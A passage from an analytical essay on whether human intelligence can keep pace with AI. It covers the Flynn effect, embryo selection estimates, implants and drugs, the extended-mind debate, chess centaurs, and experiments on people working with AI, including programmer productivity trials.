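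Publishers of IQ tests update them from time to time with a new sample and set its average to 100. Average IQ would therefore stay at 100 even if everyone became much more able. To find out whether ability has changed, researchers give an old test to new people and score it by the old norms.

### The Flynn effect and its reversal

Newer generations have scored higher on intelligence tests than earlier ones. This rise is known as the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, two large meta-analyses estimated the rise at about three IQ points per decade over the past century. The United States has gained at about that rate, while *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* mentions countries that gained seven or eight points per decade.

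A gain of three IQ points per decade adds up to 30 points, or two standard deviations, over a century. Taken literally, this would mean that the average person of the 1920s had an IQ of about 70 by the norms of the 2020s. Psychologists today consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability at around that score, and half the population of the 1920s was plainly not disabled. Some of the gain must therefore be in skills that raise test scores, such as sorting things into abstract categories, and not in overall ability. The pattern across tests fits this explanation. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austrian scores from 2005 to 2018, reports that gains worldwide have been about twice as large in fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) as in crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge).

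Researchers have proposed many causes for the rise in IQ scores, including better nutrition around birth, medical care, schooling, smaller families, less lead in the blood and more practice at taking tests. Most of these are one-off improvements. Once a country has taken the lead out of its petrol and sent nearly every child to secondary school, it can't get the same gain again, so a slowdown was predictable.

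An actual fall in scores is harder to explain. The Danish study cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Dutton and Lynn suggested that scores fell in Finland because less intelligent people were having more children. Others have blamed immigration. Both explanations depend on which families the children come from, so the Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested them by comparing brothers.

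Bratsberg and Rogeberg's 2018 paper, *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, uses the scores of about 730,000 men born between 1962 and 1991 on the tests Norway gives young men before military service. Average scores rose until the men born in the mid-1970s, then fell by roughly seven points per generation. Bratsberg and Rogeberg then looked only at differences between brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so if a change in which parents have children had caused the national decline, the decline would have been absent or much weaker within families. The brothers' scores also showed the rise, the turning point and the fall.

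This is good evidence that something in the environment changed quickly enough to affect brothers differently. It doesn't identify the cause, and it isn't direct evidence about women. It also can't show that young Norwegians became worse at thinking, because the test may have become outdated. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of research on these tests, reports sharp Norwegian declines in arithmetic and vocabulary. Storsve and colleagues attribute them to calculators and other digital tools and to outdated words in the vocabulary test. A man who has never needed to do long division in his head will score lower than his father did, but he may be just as able to design a computer.

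For the forecasts, the rate matters more than the cause. If the old rise in IQ scores resumed everywhere tomorrow, it would add about six points in twenty years. That gain would be good for a society, but tiny compared with the growth in machine abilities that double every year or faster.

### Choosing among embryos

Deliberate improvement might go faster. Embryo selection, the method closest to practical use, adds a step to in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body.

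1. A clinic fertilizes several eggs from one couple and lets the embryos grow for a few days.
2. It removes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA.
3. A computer calculates a polygenic score for each embryo. This is a prediction of a trait that adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants.
4. The parents have the embryo with the highest score implanted first.

The expected gain is the product of two numbers. The first is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a batch is, on average, above the batch's mean. For a bell curve, this is 0.56 for the best of two, 1.54 for the best of ten, and 2.51 for the best of a hundred. The second is how many IQ points one standard deviation of the prediction is worth among embryos from the same parents.

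Shulman and Bostrom made the best-known estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings and simulated ten million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper. Choosing the best of ten embryos gains on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points, over choosing one at random.

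Using the full 7.5 points assumes that a clinic can read each embryo's genetic potential without error, which nobody could do in 2014 and nobody can do now. The figure is the genetic standard deviation among embryos from the same parents. If genes account for half the variance in IQ (the square of the standard deviation), and about half of that genetic variance is among children of the same parents, then the genetic variance among the embryos is a quarter of the total. The square root of a quarter is a half, so their genetic standard deviation is half the population's 15 points, or 7.5.

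Polygenic scores predict differences in ability less well between siblings than between unrelated people. In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, Lin and Plomin (2025) combined two public scores and found that they accounted for 12 percent of the variance in ability in early adulthood, a correlation of about 0.35. They tested this on unrelated people, but parents selecting embryos are choosing between siblings. Among unrelated people, a score can predict well partly because it identifies children whose parents are educated or well off, which doesn't help distinguish between embryos with the same parents. Researchers at King's College London compared twins within families in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* and found that about half of the predictive power came from differences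 between families. If the same is true of Lin and Plomin's score, its correlation within families is about 0.17.

A newer commercial score does considerably better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports that it accounts for 16.4 percent of the variance among unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. The researchers also tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings and, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests, estimated its association with ability within families at about 0.45. The company keeps the score's exact formula secret, but outside researchers with access to the data can repeat the validation. The correction is legitimate in principle, because parents care about ability rather than scores on a short test, but it raises the estimate a good deal, so an error in it would matter.

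An association of 0.45 means that when two siblings' scores differ by one standard deviation of the general population, their abilities differ on average by 0.45 × 15, or 6.75 points. The standard deviation of scores among siblings is about 0.71 times the population's, so one standard deviation among sibling embryos corresponds to 0.71 × 6.75, or about 4.8 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains 1.54 times that, or about 7.3 points.

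| Number of embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points | Gain with the commercial score (0.45 within families) | Gain with the public scores (about 0.17 within families) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 |

These gains are averages, and they are small compared with the difference between siblings, which is typically 11 or 12 IQ points. Many couples who chose the top-ranked embryo would therefore have a child who scored lower than an unscreened brother or sister.

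Gains in real clinics would also be smaller than those in the table, because few couples have ten healthy embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or implantation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about three points with the scores then available. When it modelled the losses in two groups of IVF patients, the estimate fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points. If losses reduced the 7.3 points in the same proportion, only one or two points would remain. Younger couples with more eggs would lose less.

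No one has yet followed a large group of children whose parents selected them as embryos for intelligence until they were old enough for a reliable test. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review, notes that clinics in some countries already offer embryo screening for disease risk. According to another review, *Foretelling the Future*, most of the data on this screening come from models rather than clinical outcomes.

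IVF could ever account for at most roughly one in ten births in the United States, according to the cost-benefit analysis. Even if all of those births involved selection that gained the full 7.3 points, the average IQ of that generation would rise by about 0.7 points, which the Flynn effect used to produce in less than three years. The number of people with exceptionally high IQs would change more. About 13 or 14 people in 10,000 have an IQ above 145, compared with about 60 in 10,000 among the selected children. In the generation as a whole, the number would rise by about a third.

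If the number of exceptional people rose by a third, research might speed up noticeably, but only once the additional people had grown up. If parents choose an embryo in late 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and turn 18 in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicts for the singularity. She might finish a doctorate around 2055. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

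### How far selection could go

Shulman and Bostrom were more impressed by iterated embryo selection, a technique that doesn't exist yet. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them, and turn those into eggs and sperm in six months or less. It would cross these to make new embryos, pick the best again, and repeat. Ten rounds might take five years, compared with about 250 years for ten human generations. If every round gained as much as the first, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten would add more than a hundred IQ points by the 2014 figures. Later rounds would gain less as the embryos became more alike, and the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

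The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that human DNA contains far more than enough useful variation for that. Suppose that *N* genetic variants affect intelligence, each by the same small amount, and that everyone has an independent 50% chance of getting the better version of each. If *N* is 10,000, the average person gets 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above average, which is 100 standard deviations. In general, the maximum is √*N* standard deviations above the mean, while the most exceptional person among billions is only about six above it. Hsu concludes that as long as √*N* is much greater than six, selection could produce people beyond any who have ever lived.

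Hsu supports this with evidence from maize. Plant breeders have selected for oil content for more than a hundred generations. The difference between the high and low strains is now about 32 times the original standard deviation, and selection was still making progress. This is strong evidence that breeding can take a trait far outside its natural range. A brain, however, has to do many things at once, and genetic variants whose effects add up neatly between IQs of 70 and 145 might not do so far above that range. One hundred standard deviations above the mean would be an IQ of 1,600, which isn't a meaningful score. Hsu's argument makes it plausible that much more intelligent people are biologically possible, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent they could be.

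The obstacle to iterated selection is making eggs and sperm from human stem cells reliably and safely. When it was published, the cost-benefit analysis estimated that iterated selection was more than ten years away and might not be feasible for decades. Even if a laboratory succeeded in 2035, the first children would not be old enough to work as researchers until the 2060s.

### Editing, implants and drugs

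Germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. It could in principle add variants that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. A court sent him to prison, and many countries forbid the procedure. His method changed one gene, but raising intelligence would require many changes. Lin and Plomin note that the largest known effect of a single variant accounts for less than 0.05 percent of the variance in cognitive ability. For a variant that half of all chromosomes carry, that is less than half an IQ point per copy. A gain of ten points would take more than twenty edits, even if all of them had the largest known effect and none damaged anything else. Researchers also mostly don't know which variants cause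 the difference and which merely tend to be inherited with the ones that do. That hardly matters for selection, but editing a variant that doesn't cause the difference would have no benefit.

Brain-computer interfaces, which Vinge counted among his routes to superhuman intelligence, would have the advantage of working on adults. The published successes mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a woman with a paralysing disease who could no longer speak intelligibly. Electrodes in her brain recorded her attempts to speak, and software turned them into text at 62 words per minute, less than half the rate of ordinary conversation, which is about 160 words per minute.

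Implants that restore a lost ability are weak evidence that implants could make healthy people more capable. A speech implant expresses words that the brain has already composed, which healthy people can do by speaking. To make someone more intelligent, an implant would have to improve how the brain composes them. The closest results concern memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the memory centres of epilepsy patients with patterns recorded during each patient's own successful recall, and the patients' scores on memory tasks improved by about a third. Nobody knows whether a healthy person would gain as much, or whether better recall of pictures would make anyone better at science.

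Drugs also work on adults, and researchers have tested them on healthy volunteers. Meta-analyses by Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) found average improvements in mental performance of 0.12 standard deviations from modafinil, a drug against sleepiness, and 0.21 from methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders. These would be about two and three points on an IQ scale, and they are improvements in performance after a dose, not lasting changes. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave such drugs to 40 volunteers who had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit into a knapsack. The volunteers worked harder on the drugs, but their choices got worse.

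### The case for strong amplification

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks people should try for much larger gains anyway. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he asks how to make many people who are very good at solving difficult problems, and reviews options including changing genes, adding neurons and connecting brains to machines. He labels the figures in his summary table "made-up numbers", so they reflect his judgement and are not evidence. Readers objected in comments that wrongly connected neurons are a bigger problem in an adult brain than too few neurons, and that he underrates brain-computer interfaces.

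Benson-Tilsen argues in a separate *FAQ* against starting with small improvements and working upwards. The hard part is having a good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all, and anyone who has such a reason probably has a method that can also be made strong. The argument fits the drugs, since higher scores on one task can go with worse decisions on another. It also explains the appeal of genetic methods, since researchers can check a polygenic score against the abilities of thousands of living adults before anyone uses it on an embryo.

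The urgency comes from concern about AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They see making people smarter as a promising use of the time gained, because smarter people might work out how to build superintelligence safely. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen also says he expects human intelligence amplification to lower the risk that AGI destroys humanity, though he asks for counterarguments and acknowledges that he could persuade himself otherwise. One worry is that some of the smarter people would work for AI companies and speed up the development of dangerous AI.

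The economist Robin Hanson doubts that improvements in intelligence speed up further improvements in the way these hopes and the intelligence explosion seem to require. In a 1998 reply to Vinge, he pointed out that people make the easiest improvements first, so the next ones are harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then slowly. Average IQ rose for decades without accelerating, and computers made engineers far more productive without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips they designed also became more complicated.

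Choosing from a single batch of embryos shows the diminishing returns Hanson would predict. With the commercial score, choosing from ten embryos gains 7.3 points, and adding ninety more embryos gains less than another five. The maize is a counterexample, at least for breeding, because each round of crossing creates new combinations for the next round to choose from. So easy gains need not run out soon if iterated selection ever works. Hanson's remark about the engineers is harder to answer, because even a generation with much higher IQs might find that its remaining problems had become harder at about the same rate.

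Whichever genetic method is used, the people both sides of this dispute are discussing would start work in the second half of the century. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI in the meantime, so they can count on these people. If AI development instead continues and reaches the human level by the 2030s or 2040s, the researchers who build the machines will have much the same brains as those of 2026, although they may have far better tools.

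## Should human ability be measured with or without tools?

The engineers who build AI in the 2030s will have brains much like today's, so they can become far more able only with outside help from software, colleagues, libraries and AI itself. Several critics of the singularity think that any measure of human intelligence should include this help, and that comparing machines with unaided brains makes people look easier to overtake than they are.

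The critics are right that Good's argument works only if machines outdo engineers who have their software. But once an engineer's tools include the machine being tested, the comparison is informative only while she can still improve on what the machine does alone. In many experiments, people using a machine did no better than the machine by itself.

### A notebook as part of a mind

The philosophical argument for including tools comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and the same David Chalmers who later defined AI+. It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often use the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes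 as fast as the button does, most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently, since the only obvious difference is that it lies outside her skull.

They then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Their reasons are that he nearly always consults the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at it, and trusts its contents without further thought. He also wrote the address down because he had once accepted it, though they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

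Clark and Chalmers argue that a resource like Otto's notebook can be part of the mind even though someone could take it away, as long as it is generally there when needed. Brains also stop working properly in sleep or after too much drink. Clark and Chalmers use the term "Naked Mind" for what a person can bring to a task anywhere, and they agree that it is interesting in its own right, but they don't limit thinking to it. On this view, testing an engineer without her computer leaves out part of her mind. The "most intelligent human" in Chalmers's definition of AI+ should presumably be allowed a notebook too.

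It is less clear whether she should be allowed an AI assistant. Many people now always have one available, but a careful user checks its answers, and most of them contain information she had not accepted before. Under the conditions for Otto's notebook, the more blindly she trusts the assistant, the more it counts as part of her mind. A person who copied out all its answers would then have the most extended mind, but her blind trust is an odd reason to credit her with the assistant's ability.

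Clark and Chalmers point out that removing a tool makes the combined system of person and tool less competent, just as removing part of the brain would. By the same test, the person isn't contributing to the work if it goes on as well without her.

### Intelligence in civilizations

François Chollet, creator of the AI programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that the power to improve technology belongs to civilizations. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have heard a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. That child could not have done physics, despite having much the same brain as a modern physicist. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve all its problems. Chollet concluded that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". In his view, billions of people with books, computers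 and mathematics may eventually build a superhuman AI, but a single AI could not build its successor alone, just as a single person could not build the first one. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *A Second Human Singularity?* reports a related view among some researchers, who think that the brain's biology stopped changing 60,000 to 70,000 years ago and that culture then drove the growth of mental powers.

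The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in the *New Yorker* in 2021. He compared a self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A programmer who writes a better compiler can make it run faster by using it to translate its own code. Translating it again changes nothing, because its method of translating is still the same. Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does occur, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole" (quoted in de Vries, *Until Its Time Comes*).

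The software engineer Ramez Naam considers organizations to be greater-than-human intelligences that already exist. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Naam's example of the chipmaker Intel, whose faster chips go into the computers that help design the next chips. This is the kind of feedback loop Good described, but Intel's growth slowed as the company became larger. Vinding adds that even if there were a million times as many software designers, they would soon run short of hardware and energy.

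Intel is a weaker counterexample than it seems because its improvement loop depended on many hundreds of engineers, who didn't think any faster as the chips got faster. Good's intelligence explosion is supposed to start when machines replace the engineers.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the newest version of the social argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the phrase "human scale" because they see human intelligence as "already a collective property, not an individual one". They describe language, writing and bureaucracy as earlier intelligence explosions, in which people combined into larger thinking units while individual brains stayed the same. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system he belonged to was functionally more intelligent than he was. Evans et al. expect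 the next explosion to come from "centaurs", mixed groups in which one person may direct many AI agents or one AI may serve many people.

Evans and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, improve partly by producing something like a debate among several points of view. This behavior emerged when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers. The result supports the claim that good reasoning is social, but it undermines the idea that the group must include people, since the model's debate has none. Evans and colleagues say that humans will stay involved, but they expect most of the minds taking part to be non-biological. Their reasons for wanting people there, chiefly that no intelligence should regulate itself, concern good government and don't show that the group would think less well without people.

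Other critics apply the point to the word "superintelligence". One version, which circulates on internet forums, holds that superintelligence is ordinary intelligence with better equipment: more speed, more memory and instant sharing between copies. The strong form of this argument claims that there is a complete list of ways to think, so no machine could add a new one, but nobody has shown this. Without that claim, the argument is plausible, but it doesn't mean people could keep up. An engineer can use a machine's memory to look things up, but she can't think at its speed or make copies of herself.

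Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Chollet and the others are mostly right that human techne has risen enormously while brains have changed little. Whether human techne will keep rising as fast as the machines' own ability is a separate question.

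### AI against people who use AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that biology limits human ability. They argue that modern people, who can alter a planet's climate, are "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, almost entirely because of knowledge and tools. They conclude that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help.

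This is close to true by definition. A person with an AI can copy its answer, so the AI can't outperform her as long as she knows when to copy it and has time to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this condition fails in chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the computer, but they attribute this to human slowness and think that speed rarely matters elsewhere. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

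In slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes limits of computation, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where more computing helps a player find a better move. In medical research, more computing can't supply the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

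Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, because these events depend heavily on chance and good forecasters are already close to the highest accuracy possible. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. This second prediction is narrow. Many people give to charity willingly, so an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers wouldn't refute it.

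Eliezer Yudkowsky had answered the civilization argument eight years earlier, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Human knowledge of Go fits Chollet's argument well, since masters learn from other masters and from a vast store of recorded games. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge, yet it surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. In Go, at least, a single system did better than people who could draw on their civilization's accumulated knowledge.

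Yudkowsky also thinks that civilizations make poor use of their brains. People exchange ideas slowly, through speech, and each newborn has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas knowledge can be copied from one machine to another. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. If AI researchers' minds ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed as they were, Yudkowsky would expect progress perhaps 50 times as fast. This is only a guess, but it allows for the bottlenecks that Chollet and Vinding stress and still leaves a huge effect.

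The examples from games prove less than the argument about speed. Go has exact rules, so a program can simulate millions of games, but a chemist has to wait for the experiment. Thousands of people can't usefully work together on one chess move, though they can divide up the work of a science. Yudkowsky's reply shows that Chollet's premise isn't generally true, but it doesn't establish how many tasks are like Go, or whether a person working with the machine can still contribute to them.

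### How chess teams lost their advantage

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov's explanation was that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. This is reasonable, though one match is weak evidence.

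An online chess tournament in 2005 allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using several ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong player with a computer and a worse method.

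Human-computer teams kept some advantage over unaided programs into the 2010s, between one and two decades after Deep Blue. Then the programs improved until people seldom had anything to correct. Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use programs, and they have drawn almost every game in recent world championship finals. Near-perfect play leaves little room for anyone to show an advantage, so the draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing. But few experts would now expect a grandmaster to improve a top program's results by overruling it.

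### Experiments on people and AI together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern outside chess. Their 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

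The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one experiment on bird photographs, people identified 81 percent correctly and the AI 73 percent, while together they reached 90 percent. In another, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent.

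Most of these experiments asked people to choose among fixed answers, and most used AI systems older than today's chatbots. Combining people with AI looked more promising for creating things, such as text or images, but few experiments tested this. In a randomised trial, also from 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and gave half of the doctors access to a more capable system, OpenAI's GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points above the doctors who didn't have it. But it worked from cases that were already written up, and in a hospital someone would first have to examine the patient and decide what to write down.

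These results contradict the assumption that a person using an AI always does at least as well as the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, and a person who checks them all corrects half of its mistakes but also overrules 3 percent of its correct answers. A more accurate AI leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overrule, so improving on its results becomes harder.

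| AI alone, correct answers | Mistakes she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | AI and person together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 15 | 735 |
| 900 | 50 | 27 | 923 |
| 990 | 5 | About 30 | About 965 |

In general, if the AI is right with probability *M*, and she corrects a fraction *c* of its mistakes and spoils a fraction *s* of its correct answers, the score together is

*M* + *c*(1 − *M*) − *sM*.

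She helps only if *c*(1 − *M*) is larger than *sM*. With the numbers above, she stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches about 94 percent, even though her own judgement hasn't become worse. In practice, the threshold is probably lower, because the mistakes a better AI still makes tend to be harder to spot.

### Programmers before and after better AI

Programming is closer to the work that would drive an intelligence explosion than tasks with bird photographs are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The trial included 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established software projects. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. For nearly all the tasks,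 a simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed. When it was, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it. After the study, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent. According to *AI-driven Software Development (2026)*, the researchers attributed the slowdown partly to the time spent reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions.

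The rules let developers ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help. A developer who always judged this correctly could have saved time, or at least lost none, so poor judgement about when to use the tool must explain part of the lost time, unless the experiment's design distorted the result. Becker and colleagues think distortion is unlikely to be the main explanation, but they warn against applying the result to other settings or to later AI.

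METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 percent for developers from the first trial (confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more) and by an estimated 4 percent for new recruits (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero. The comparison had also become unreliable, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have saved them the most time on those tasks, so METR thought the true gain was likely larger. It announced that it would change the study's design.

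Unaided programmers are becoming hard to recruit for a fixed human baseline because some developers won't work without AI. Workplace records don't fully replace experiments with unaided programmers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, data from the company Faros on 22,000 developers showed in May 2026 that individual gains had persisted. But review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. These records have no randomised comparison group, so AI may not be the only cause of the changes.

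The person's job has changed as well. *Vibe Coding* reports that AI agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain nothing a human wrote. Google's chief executive says that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code and engineers approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this shift in human work towards specifying what AI should do and supervising it. But approval adds ability only if the engineers catch mistakes that the AI would have left in.

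### What happens to the unaided person

People can catch an AI's mistakes only if they have the skill it is replacing. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether people still acquire that skill when they use AI. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group averaged 67 percent. The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better on the quiz than those who just handed over the work.

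The trial concerns learning over about an hour, so it can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that they do. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths and some after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods.

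If the effect is real, a baseline of "people without tools" could be lower in 2035 than in 2025. Machines would then pass unaided people sooner, partly because people had got worse. To avoid this, a forecaster has to fix the baseline at a date before AI assistance was common.

### When the machine competes with itself

People using AI can keep outperforming AI alone if they have information it lacks, such as why a customer wanted the software or how a patient looked, or if they can check an answer much more easily than they could produce it. They also need enough time. Suppose a person takes 15 minutes to check one piece of work, so she can check 32 in an eight-hour day, while ten copies of an AI each produce 32 a day. She can check a tenth of the output and let the rest through, which cuts her average contribution per piece to a tenth. Or she can check everything, which limits the group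 to a tenth of what the AIs could produce without her. Better judgement wouldn't remove this choice, though an AI that helped her check might.

If she accepts nearly all of the AI's answers, her score with AI becomes the AI's own score. A definition that requires machines to surpass people with the best available tools can then never be met, as in the invented example where human ability grows in proportion to machine ability. People would appear to keep up only because the AI was being compared with itself. If she overrules the AI badly, her score with AI falls below the AI's own, so the definition could be met even if the AI had not improved at all.

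A forecaster can avoid both problems by reporting scores for the person without AI, the AI without the person, and the two together. For Good's argument, the difference between the last two matters most, because it shows whether people still add anything to the design of machines. They could stop adding anything while every engineer is still employed, so employment is a poor guide to when that happens. Narayanan observes that radiology is projected to grow for decades, and that the reason doesn't seem to be any identified ability in which radiologists outperform AI.

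## Is human-level intelligence a special threshold?

Accounts of the singularity usually assume that progress changes course once machines overtake people, but it isn't obvious why it should. An improvement from 99 to 101 percent of human ability is about the same size as one from 97 to 99. The best reason to expect a change is that people currently design the machines, so a machine that was better at this could take over the job. But that would require skill at designing machines, not human intelligence in general. Machines might become skilled enough before they match people at everything else, long afterwards, or never.

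### What the choice of units decides

To say that machines have reached the human level, we need a way to compare them with people, and researchers don't agree on one. One difficulty the philosopher Toby Ord identifies in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is that there is no agreed definition of intelligence. AI researchers mostly avoid this problem by testing many capabilities and counting the tasks a system solves. Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. By his definition, a system that learned the same tasks as another from a thousandth as many examples would be far more intelligent, even though the two would score equally on the usual tests.

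The other difficulty is that even a ranking of all systems by intelligence that everyone accepted wouldn't determine how far apart the systems are, so someone has to choose the numbers. Ord's example is the Elo rating used in chess. It is based on a simpler measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

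Suppose a chess program starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 40 Elo points a year. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of beating the opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

For the same games, the Elo points show steady progress, the odds show exponential growth, and the percentage of games won suggests that progress has almost stopped. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is best called linear or exponential, and measures of overall AI progress have the same problem.

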